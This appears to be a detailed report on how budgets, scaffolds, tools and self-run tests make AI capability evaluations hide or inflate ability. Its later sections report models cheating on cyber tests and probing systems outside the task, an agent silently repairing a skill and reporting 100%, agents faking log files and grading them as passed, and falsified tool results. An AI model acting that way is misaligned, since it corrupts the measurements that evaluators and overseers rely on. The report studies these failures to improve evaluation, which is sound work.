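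It is less clear whose ability these scores measure, because many scaffolds answered questions with ordinary program code and never called GPT-5.4-mini. In one scaffold by Opus 4.7, code answered almost every question, so the scaffold's accuracy of 0.879 is evidence about Opus 4.7's programming ability. In the runs that Qian and colleagues had records for, accuracy rose with the share of questions that code answered (correlation 0.72). Some of the gain still seems to come from GPT-5.4-mini, since a scaffold by Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.870 although code alone answered fewer than half of the questions.

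Anyone can copy a finished scaffold, so its code counts as part of the configuration if the concern is what people could do with GPT-5.4-mini. But scores that come mostly from code are nearly useless for finding out what the small model could do on questions that no programmer has prepared for.

In *Evo-Bench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a harder design problem. Each had up to 20 rounds of revision and 48 hours to improve one general-purpose scaffold for web research, office work and other agent tasks. The same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then used each redesigned scaffold on 448 new tasks. It scored 29.7 out of 100 with the simple starting scaffold and 46.3 with the best redesign, by GPT-5.6 Sol. A combination of specialised scaffolds built by people scored 47.5. GPT-5.6 Sol's redesign raised the score for web research, where the starting scaffold had no search tools,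 from 11.7 to 44.5. It raised the score for general tasks from 48.4 to 59.4 and hardly improved office work.

Most of the designers also stopped early because they proposed code that didn't work or got stuck in repetitive reasoning. Two of the models produced better scaffolds when Huang and colleagues allowed them more rounds and time. But Kimi K2.7 Code used all 20 rounds and finished second to last, while Qwen3.7-Max stopped after 15 and came fourth.

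*Evo-Bench* also includes a model that did best with a scaffold it designed itself. GLM-5.2 scored 38.0 with the starting scaffold, 42.7 with one designed by Qwen3.7-Max and 48.4 with its own. Qwen3.7-Max's scaffold improved GLM-5.2's web research but cut its score on the general tasks from 73.4 to 46.9. GLM-5.2 also designed better scaffolds than Qwen3.7-Max for the two other models they both designed for, so the result may reflect design skill more than any special knowledge of itself.

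These figures call for some caution because Huang and colleagues ran each experiment only once. They also deliberately chose tasks on which the scaffold makes a difference, so the gains are larger than they would be on an ordinary mix of tasks. They chose the tasks using scaffolds from four models, three of which, including GLM-5.2, took the top three places. This selection may have favoured the kinds of improvement those models tend to make.

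### When the gains fail to hold up

Redesigning a scaffold involves repeated attempts, which raise the chance of success even if the scaffold never changes. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of redesign from that of repeated attempts by giving every method the same number of attempts. On 89 command-line tasks, three models averaged 68.2% with a single attempt. When each model made five independent attempts and picked the one it judged best, the average rose to 72.3%. Putting the same effort into rewriting a shared scaffold over five rounds gave an average of 67.4%, and GPT-5.4 fell from 75.3% to 69.7%.

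The models in that comparison had no way to check whether they had solved a task. When Wang and colleagues gave them access to the tests that decide success, repeated attempts still scored higher than the rewritten scaffold, at 82.0% compared with 69.7%. Rewriting helped in long, unfamiliar games that show progress as the agent plays. On ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games, adapting the scaffold to each game scored 80% higher than revising the attempt within a fixed scaffold. Without such feedback, a model has little basis for judging which of its changes are improvements.

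*Harness-R1* (2026) gives a similar explanation for why strong models failed when they were only prompted to edit another agent's scaffold. Their edits were valid code and looked sensible, but the models never reran the agent to check whether it succeeded more often. The gains were unstable and sometimes negative. Keeping only the edits that helped in a rerun made the process more reliable.

Some real gains come from a larger budget. In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 5% of 40 programming tasks with the original scaffold and 42.5% after an unrestricted rewrite, which also raised the turn limit from 12 to 28. A more controlled process kept the limit at 12 and still reached 40%, so better design could account for nearly all of the improvement in this case.

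Models are also getting better at this work. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) tests agents on building AI systems, including the scaffolds of other agents. Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat the human baseline on all six tasks, although its scores left considerable room to improve. As models become better designers, the tests they design for themselves should miss less of their ability, but each new model may also find configurations that earlier ones overlooked.

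### What an evaluator can do

The simplest remedy is to start again with a fresh agent. An evaluator can pass on the files and results from the first attempt, as in the Fulcrum handoff, or run several independent attempts, as Wang and colleagues did. Doing some of each makes sense, because a summary that calls the task impossible might make the next agent less likely to keep trying. But Bobadilla-Suarez (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argues that choosing the best answer from several agents can only reach the ceiling of the best single agent sooner. On this view, exceeding that ceiling requires changing the scaffold or the model.

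An evaluator can also stop the agent from quitting early, but instructions alone may not be enough. In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, the share of runs that ended without checking the work rose from 15% to 30% on one group of tasks when the scaffold relied on rules in the prompt, without code to block early exits. No runs ended this way with the scaffold that reached 40%.

Forcing an agent to continue can also waste the budget, as the submission gate did. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents that knew their budget kept consulting a useless source until the budget was nearly gone. Doubling the budget roughly doubled these calls but did not increase success. Extra work can even undo a success. *Termination Lag* (2026) cites research in which programming agents wrote a correct fix and then lost it in later edits. An evaluator who forces an agent to continue should therefore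 save and test every version. The test record should also list the distinct approaches the agent tried, because the amount of budget used is a poor measure of effort when the agent is forced to use it.

Using a second model to design the scaffold addresses the other weakness. The results of Qian and colleagues suggest choosing a strong builder and giving it plenty of time to reason. Opus 4.7's scaffolds raised the small model's accuracy to 0.711 at the lowest reasoning effort and 0.856 at the highest, whereas the number of trial runs a builder made was almost unrelated to the final result. The results also suggest using several builders, because the best scaffolds corrected an average of about 83% of the small model's original errors individually and 97% together. The model under test should be one of the builders, since GLM-5.2 did better with its own scaffold than with another model's.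 The evaluator then has to confirm the gains on tasks that no builder has seen, and record how much of the work the tested model did.

Redesigns can be expensive. In *Evo-Bench*, a single redesign by GPT-5.6 Sol cost more than $500, while GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max produced theirs for less than $40 each. An evaluator on a small budget might still learn a lot from a cheap second designer, because any valid success it elicits overturns the agent's verdict of "not capable".

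## How much ability do the budget, tools and scaffold of a test hide?

An agent that uses everything a test allows can still fail because the test allows too little. AISI's set of narrow cybersecurity tasks includes six that would each take a human expert more than eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of these on every attempt, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. When AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth every time too.

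Researchers can measure how much ability a limit hides by changing the limit while keeping the model and the tasks the same. Most of the evidence concerns token budgets and scaffolds, with less on tools, time limits, refusals and faulty software.

### Token budgets

A run ends when it reaches its token limit, even if the agent was about to succeed. The agent can't tell how close it was to succeeding, and a scoring program records a zero regardless.

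In March 2026, AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, reported on models released through November 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes runs of up to 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. The newer models productively used budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less. Before the newer models, extra budget had rarely changed results, because models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from a mistake.

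AISI found that success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

Each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, or roughly 5 points for each. The pattern has to break down eventually, since no success rate can pass 100%. Each doubling also requires as many additional tokens as the entire budget before it. Single runs were still cheap, costing AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60 at the 50-million-token limit. The expense comes from repeating many tasks many times, and AISI concedes that its samples were too small to estimate the true success rates precisely.

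Longer tasks need larger token budgets. "The Last Ones" is a cyber range, a simulated company network that the agent has to attack in 32 steps. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI reported that with up to 100 million tokens, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts. AISI expects performance to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models. But a large budget is not always enough. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an openly available model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled under the same limit.

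In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five other benchmarks to see whether these results hold outside cybersecurity. The models dated from May 2025 to March 2026, and all used the same simple scaffold. The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget grew from the largest typically used in published evaluations to the largest in the study.

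| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
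| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems and varied widely between models. The small gains on the two software benchmarks partly reflect generous starting budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, reports a gain of about 25% on these benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 1 million tokens would therefore have missed most of the improvement from larger budgets, though little of it is lost under the usual practice.

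### A score is one point on a curve

AISI concludes that a model's capability on a set of tasks is a curve that depends on how much computation the model uses. A benchmark score is one point on that curve. If the curve is still rising where the test ends, the score is only a lower bound on the model's capability.

McFadyen and colleagues propose a way to check whether a curve has flattened. They take the gain from the last doubling of the budget and convert it to percentage points per tenfold increase:

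g = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀(2)

They call growth weak if g is below 1. By this measure, all ten models they examined on AISI's narrow cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, and all six models on TerminalBench were still improving at 10 million. All six had levelled off on HealthBench. On a benchmark of 100 tasks with five runs each, two successes in the second half of the budget are enough to count a curve as still rising, so a result close to the threshold could easily be due to chance.

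Across 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent had needed for a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, although individual tasks varied a lot. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, while short ones still get a full attempt. The model will look good at short tasks and bad at long ones, whether or not it is.

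A limited token budget distorts a common measure of progress, the *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability (80% in AISI's estimates). For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. The higher figure is less certain. The longest task in the set took 12 hours when AISI described it in its earlier post, so the 14-hour horizon appears to be an extrapolation.

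The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller. These estimates are based on few models and very few long tasks, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The finding that improvement looks faster at larger budgets is more credible, because McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets, mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably.

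AISI chose the 2.5-million-token limit for its trend estimates, knowing that it understates what models can do. Without a limit, recent models succeed so often on these tasks that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The low limit keeps models comparable over time, which makes the results useful for tracking progress but not for stating how capable a model is.

### The number of attempts

If a test accepts only one answer, a model can fail even when its second answer would have been right. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers in a run and counted the run as a success if any of them was correct. Compared with counting only the first answer, this raised the average score on every benchmark, with the smallest gain on FrontierMath (6.4 points) and the largest on Humanity's Last Exam (17.3 points).

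Feedback made some of these gains larger. In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. Allowing repeated answers raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam by 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. Someone who needs the answer to an exam question can't provide that feedback, so the score with feedback isn't a lower bound on what the model would achieve for them. In the password case, the program provides feedback by accepting or rejecting each guess, so a test that allowed one guess and no feedback would be harder than the real task.

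The scoring rule also assumes that somebody can recognise the correct answer among several. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

An evaluator can instead divide a budget among several independent runs. On Humanity's Last Exam, one long run solved 41.7% of the questions, while ten runs, each with a tenth of the tokens, solved 60.6% between them. On FrontierMath the difference was only 2.8 points, and three of the newest models did worse when the budget was divided, because each run was too short. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found a similar trade-off in four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Every system kept improving over the whole range, but beyond some point starting a fresh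 session added more than continuing the old one, which an agent confined to a single session cannot do.

### Where more computation adds little or does harm

HealthBench is the clearest case of a test whose usual budget hides almost no ability. Every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget hundreds of times larger added 0.3 points. AISI suggests that computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. A model that answers a medical question without tools has little to check its answer against. McFadyen and colleagues do not call this a limit of the models, because a different scaffold or a better grader might show improvement.

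Their data also show that on four of the five benchmarks, more than 90% of the runs without feedback ended before the model ran out of tokens, because it kept submitting essentially the same answer. More tokens alone would not have changed those results.

The benefit of extra budget can differ even within cybersecurity. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared Cybench, an offensive security benchmark, with BOTS v1, a defensive one. Success rose with spending on Cybench, but extra budget and tool use brought no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1, where Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score in a comparatively cheap run. AISI's finding that cyber evaluations need large budgets may therefore apply to attack but not to defence.

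More computation can also lower a score. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) gave two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters between 500 and 16,000 tokens for each of 60 competition maths problems. Accuracy peaked at about 12,000 tokens and then fell. Those models are small, well behind the frontier and had no agent's tools, so the result is little evidence about a 50-million-token cyber attack. But Anthropic saw Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes keep revising a working program until it introduced a bug. McFadyen and colleagues counted the best result from any point in a run, so their curves cannot show this kind of decline.

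A flat curve may also come from a model's training. *Budget Internalization* (2026) examined models trained by reinforcement learning under a fixed token limit. The training improved their accuracy within the limit but reduced how much they later gained from a larger budget. Two models with the same score at a small budget can therefore have very different amounts of hidden ability.

### Scaffolds

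A scaffold determines what input a model gets before each step and what happens to its output. A model that has worked in only one scaffold has nothing to compare it with, and during a run, a failure caused by the scaffold looks the same to the model as one caused by a hard task.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) measured the scaffold's effect, with predictions and methods registered in advance. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Five models attempted 139 questions three times each in three scaffolds. In ReAct, the standard design, the model alternates between reasoning and acting in one loop. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the same model takes all three roles, and the rater can send an answer back for more work. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model writes a plan without using tools,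 then follows it from a fresh prompt.

The table shows accuracy on the harder questions (Level 2), calculated from Starace's counts and excluding runs ended by a known software error.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
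| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

The scaffold changed Opus 4.7's score by 28 percentage points. An evaluator who used only ReAct would have placed Opus 4.7 about 20 points below GPT-5.5, but with the planner-actor-rater scaffold Opus was nearly 6 points ahead. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. That was true of the three Claude models on the easier questions, where the gap between scaffolds shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus, but on the harder questions Opus had the largest gap of all.

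The design of the loop doesn't account for all 28 points, because the ReAct scaffold also had different tools. It used a web browser where the other two used a search tool, and it had no text editor. The two structured scaffolds shared the same tools, so comparing them better isolates the effect of the loop's design. The difference was about 1 point for Opus, while Gemini gained 11 points from planning first and Haiku lost 26. On the easier questions, too, Haiku scored about half as much with the planner-then-executor scaffold as with ReAct. A more elaborate scaffold can therefore hide ability as well as bring it out, and the best scaffold for one model may be the worst for another. Starace's remedy takes little effort, since running even one alternative scaffold shows whether a score is fragile.

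Hidden ability matters more when a score has to stay below a danger threshold. One Anthropic test measures how much a model can speed up a kernel, a small program that does the heavy calculation in machine learning. Claude Opus 4.6's best speedup was 190 times with the standard scaffold and 427 times with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speedup would take a human expert about 8 hours and a 300-fold speedup about 40. The change of scaffold therefore moved the result from just under a working day of expert effort to more than a working week. Because these are the best results from each scaffold, luck may account for part of the difference.

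Anthropic took the result as a sign of "some capability overhang constrained by current tooling". Relying mainly on a survey of 16 staff, it still judged that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, but it called the case for that judgment more tenuous than for any earlier model. The model had already passed most of the automated tests in the standard scaffold. The experimental scaffold mattered because it showed that the model's distance from the next threshold was unknown.

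### Does a better scaffold reveal ability or supply it?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how few actions it takes compared with people. In September 2026, the benchmark's maker, the ARC Prize Foundation, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with a second scaffold, the Provider Adapter.

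The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward any notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations. ARC Prize tested both at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model reasons.

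| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A larger budget doesn't explain the difference. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, while the 62.7% run cost about $26,000. On games that both scaffolds solved, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained how the official scaffold could hide ability. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and it also dropped the oldest moves once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. So GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, had to work out each game again every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%,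 and it produced only about a sixth as much output. OpenAI sells the interface that provides these features, so it had a reason to recommend them, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed an even larger effect.

Sol could not have reported this problem, because the scaffold had deleted the evidence that Sol understood a game a moment earlier. People had trouble spotting the problem too. OpenAI's staff read the transcripts and at first thought the model "didn't appear too bright", and ARC Prize had formed a similar impression of an earlier model.

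TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the 99.9% belongs to an assembled system, while OpenAI sells a model. Whether that objection holds depends on what the scaffold contributed. The Provider Adapter contains no rules for the games and no programs that solve them. It preserves and condenses what the model has already seen and thought. Sol reached only 38.3% with these memory features, far below Astra's score. The two models played different sets of games, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the ability to solve the puzzles was Astra's and that the Standard harness hid part of it. TNW also notes that any developer can switch the same features on, so almost any actor could use them.

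Under the Standard harness, the model has to decide what is worth writing down, which is itself a skill, and ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter does most of this for the model. The Standard score of 62.7% is therefore the relevant one for judging how well Astra manages its own memory, and the Provider Adapter score of 99.9% is the relevant one for judging what somebody could get done with Astra. ARC Prize now publishes both.

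Other scaffolds are harder to classify. In a third set-up, called PRO-LONG, Astra could also run code, and it wrote maze solvers and planning programs for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. But Astra wrote the programs itself, whereas in the study by Qian and colleagues, a stronger model's code answered questions for a weaker one. TNW also mentions a scaffold by Nvidia that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. An evaluator can't tell from the score alone whether that scaffold let the model use an ability it already had or contained the solutions. They would have to read the scaffold's code and test it on games its designers had never seen.

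### Missing tools, time limits, refusals and broken software

A missing tool is the limit an agent is most likely to notice, because a command fails with an error message. The agent in the password case could have reported that it had no disassembler and no way to download one, but it could not have known whether a disassembler would have been enough. For its cyber tests, Anthropic gives models a system with standard attack software already installed, including the disassembler Ghidra. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all six of the reverse-engineering challenges for which Anthropic reports a result, but Anthropic gives no score without the tools, so we can't tell how much they contributed. In *Evo-Bench*, web-research scores jumped after the redesign of a scaffold that had no search tools, which is a clearer sign of how much tools can contribute.

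Time limits work like token budgets but are less predictable, because the number of tokens a model can produce in an hour depends on the speed of the service it runs on. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a limit on time or turns can make a curve look flat when the model would have kept improving. They reran every attempt in which a response took longer than 90 minutes, so that slow responses would not count as failures. In Starace's study, a run that reached the time limit without an answer counted as wrong.

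Refusals can come from the model or from a filter around it. Anthropic monitored its cyber tests for refusals by the model and found no loss of performance. In Starace's study, a provider's filter blocked some runs on two ordinary GAIA questions. The logs did not include the model's reasoning at that point, so Starace could not determine what triggered the block. Such a filter can stop a run that the model itself might not have refused, and the model can't then give an explanation.

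Of the 6,255 planned runs in Starace's study, 348 never finished, mostly because of faulty software. Filters stopped 15 of these, 13 exceeded the amount of text the model could accept, and 6 hit restrictions on input files. The other 314 ended after Anthropic's web service returned an error code that Anthropic's own published software did not recognise. This error affected only the Claude models, and only in the two structured scaffolds. If these runs count as wrong answers, Opus 4.7 scores 70% on the harder questions with the planner-actor-rater scaffold, and the gap between its best and worst scaffolds is 14 points. If they are excluded, it scores 84% and the gap is 28 points.

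Anthropic also found faults in its own tests of AI research skills, including grading failures and problems with submission formats. It believes these did not change its overall assessment, because it ran each test 30 times and in most cases reported the highest score. Reporting the highest score protects against occasional errors but not against one that affects every run. A self-administered test is more vulnerable to faults, because an agent whose run crashes writes no report, and somebody outside the run has to find out whether the model or the software failed.

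## What goes wrong when a model builds, runs or grades its own test?

A faulty test can record a success that never happened as easily as it can miss a real one. When a model runs its own evaluation, it is often the only one able to catch its mistakes. Suppose the developer in the password case asks the agent to build a set of password-recovery tasks, run copies of itself on them and report a success rate. A mistake at any of these stages can make the reported rate too high or too low.

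| Stage | An error that hides ability | An error that inflates the score |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing tasks | The agent picks only programs that its tools can't open | The agent picks programs whose passwords it saw in training |
| Writing the code | A bug in the task means that no password works | The answers sit in a folder that the copies can read |
| Running the test | A crash counts as a failed attempt | A copy alters the program so that it accepts any password |
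| Grading | The grader rejects a correct answer in an unexpected format | The grader accepts a convincing explanation with a wrong password |
| Summarising | Runs that stopped early become "not capable" | The report gives the luckiest of several results and omits the rest |

Say the agent reports 8 successes in 20 runs, or 40%. A reviewer reads those eight runs and finds that three are false, which leaves 25%. Among the twelve recorded failures, which the reviewer hasn't read, two were really successes that the grader rejected. The true success rate is therefore 35%. In general,

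p = q − f + h

where p is the true success rate in this configuration, q is the reported rate, f is the share of all runs wrongly recorded as successes, and h is the share wrongly recorded as failures. Since h can't be negative, q − f never exceeds p, and p never exceeds the capability. A reviewer who removes every false success therefore has a lower bound, even without reading a single failed run. Reading the failures can raise the bound but isn't needed to make it valid. The unreviewed 40% has no such guarantee.

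### Choosing the tasks

Agents can now build a benchmark with almost no human help. For *GDPevo*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected existing benchmarks as raw material and left the rest to agents, which produced 240 business tasks such as auditing invoices and resolving customers' service problems. The agents produced the second half of the tasks in less than two days. The benchmark tests whether an agent can learn a company's private rules from five practice tasks and apply them to five new ones. All the agents that built it ran GPT-5.5, which is also one of the four models that Zhou and colleagues then tested.

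One of the building agents tried out each group of tasks. A group passed only if this agent scored roughly 40–60% without practice, gained about 10 to 30 points after studying the practice tasks and their answers, and finished below 80%. In the main experiment, GPT-5.5 scored 49.4% without practice and 64.5% with it. Both figures fall within the limits the filter had already set, so they are poor evidence of how good GPT-5.5 is at business work. With a stronger model, the same filter would have rejected more easy tasks, and the final score might have been similar. The results are more useful for comparing models and kinds of practice.

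A model that writes its own tasks may also favour problems it already knows. Tests written by people have this weakness too. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.79% on a 2025 school mathematics competition, and Anthropic is concerned that answers in the training data inflated the result. Zhou and colleagues built their tasks around company rules that are meant to be absent from any model's general knowledge. But GPT-5.5 wrote those rules, so it may still guess them more easily than another model would.

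If one agent writes the tasks, answers and grading code in a single session, the same mistake can affect all three. A task might reveal its answer, or several items in the marking scheme might reward the same decision. Zhou and colleagues therefore split the work among separate agents and accepted a group of tasks only if at least five of six reviewing agents approved it. The reviewers had not seen the builders' reasoning, but they ran the same model as the builders and probably missed many of the same mistakes.

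### Repairing the test software

Claude Opus 4.6 helped debug the software that was testing it. Anthropic judged that this posed little danger because it thinks models trained by its current methods are unlikely to have coherent and dangerous goals of their own, and because it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. It also warns that as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

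Zvi Mowshowitz collected the critics' replies in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Peter Wildeford credited Anthropic for publishing so much detail but argued that transparency cannot replace oversight, and called for independent evaluators with real authority. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh did not expect Opus 4.6 to be dangerous, but objected that Anthropic was "marking their own homework" when higher stakes called for more outside scrutiny. Mowshowitz claimed that most of the system card consists of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. That claim is broader than what Anthropic disclosed, and the card also includes trials with human participants, expert testing and checks by outside organisations.

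The critics are right that Anthropic's reasons are a weak general defence. The argument that there is no evidence of dangerous goals is partly circular if some of the evidence came from tests that the model had helped to repair. The argument from training methods needs fresh support for every new model. Anthropic itself has also become less confident since then. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi quotes the company as later rating overall alignment risk "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic refers to its increased uncertainty after disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

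Both reasons also concern a model that interferes on purpose, to look stronger or, by sandbagging, weaker. But a model can corrupt a test without either aim. According to the Opus 4.6 card, as quoted by thezvi, the model sometimes falsified the results of tools that had failed during difficult tasks. Doing so could spoil a debugging job.

*AEVAL* (Anand, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this kind from a commercial product. An agent had to test a *skill*, a package of instructions and code that teaches agents to do a particular task. The skill failed on its first run because a configuration entry was missing. The agent repaired the skill without reporting the change, ran it again and gave it a pass rate of 100%. It had written the checks after seeing the corrected output, so they fitted that output.

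How to interpret the 100% depends on the question the test was meant to answer. Anand and colleagues wanted to know whether the skill worked as its developer had written it, and it didn't. The same run might count as a success if the question were whether the agent could do the job with a broken skill, provided the checks were sound. In a capability test, the corresponding error is to repair the task until the model can solve it, for example by adding a hint or removing a step that keeps failing.

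Anand and colleagues now grade the first attempt, so a check that passes only because the agent repaired the skill counts as failed. They tried this on a skill whose instructions gave the wrong names for its commands. An ordinary evaluation scored the skill at 100% because the agent corrected the names. Under the new rule, the record showed three errors on the first attempt and two repairs, and the pass rate fell. They have tested the rule on only a few such cases so far, without a full quantitative study. The rule would also understate a model's ability if an evaluator applied it to the model's own work, since noticing and correcting mistakes is part of being competent. A capability test should let the model correct its own mistakes but not fix faults in the task it was given.

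### Running the test

Zhou and colleagues give most of the routine work of a large evaluation to a separate agent, typically running GPT-5.5. The agent copies files, starts each attempt in an isolated environment, calls the grading programs, handles failures and adds up the results. It doesn't do the grading itself, but its mistakes can still change the score. If it supplies the wrong files or fails to recover an interrupted run, the tested model fails for a reason unrelated to its ability.

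Zhou and colleagues therefore use a capable agent for this job and keep its model, prompt, tools and retry rules the same for every model tested. They save failed or contaminated attempts for inspection and repeat them, so that a technical fault isn't scored as a zero. If each model ran its own tests instead, a weak model would lose marks both for its errors at the task and for its errors in running the test.

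An agent may also invent missing results. In early trials by Anand and colleagues, when a skill needed a group of computers that was sometimes unreachable, agents produced a complete set of fake log files and graded them as a pass. After an instruction banned simulated output, the agent recorded the connection failure instead. Anand and colleagues concede that a sufficiently capable agent could ignore the instruction.

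A model can inflate its score even when people run the evaluation. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it examined had tried to cheat on some of its cyber tests. AISI counts as cheating any shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. Examples include looking up solutions online and probing systems that are not part of the task. More capable models did not generally cheat more often, which AISI takes as a sign that training details matter as well as ability.

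In one case, a configuration mistake had made the task impossible. The model tried so persistently to get around the problem that it set off a security alert at AISI. The test could not have measured the model's ability, because an honest failure would have come from the broken task and any success would have been false.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. AISI uses another language model to search for cheating, and its staff read transcripts before publishing a capability result. As far as AISI knows, no cheating has slipped into its published results, but it cannot rule out cases that nobody noticed.

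An evaluator who catches a model cheating still has to decide how to score the run. Suppose that in 100 runs a model succeeds honestly in 40, cheats in 20 and fails in 40. Its success rate is 40% if the cheated runs count as failures, 50% if the evaluator drops them and 60% if they count as successes. The choice can change a time horizon estimate far more. AISI notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating.

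A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Anthropic checked for unintended solutions when Opus 4.6 took BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, with several agents working together. It reran 11 suspect problems and the model still got eight right, so the overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Counting every cheated run as a failure can therefore underestimate the model's ability, but it is the only one of these scoring rules that guarantees a lower bound. That makes the lowest of METR's figures the safest minimum, even though it is less than a twentieth of the highest. Dropping the cheated runs gives a fair estimate only if the model cheats equally often on tasks it can solve and tasks it can't.

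### Grading the answers

Anand and colleagues blame the false 100% on the agent grading a skill it had run itself, using checks it wrote after seeing the output. Their system requires the checks to be written in advance and has a second agent do the grading. This grader sees the task, the checks, the output and a record of the run, and has no tools to alter the skill or its output.

Separate graders can still disagree. Anand and colleagues ran the same workflow three times with a Claude agent and three times with a GPT agent. Both found the same underlying faults, but the Claude agent classed an average of 41% of its suggested fixes as serious enough to block a release, while the GPT agent classed an average of 82% that way. A developer who switched graders could therefore get a different decision about the same faults. Each grader also wrote its own list of 10 to 18 checks, so their pass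 rates aren't directly comparable.

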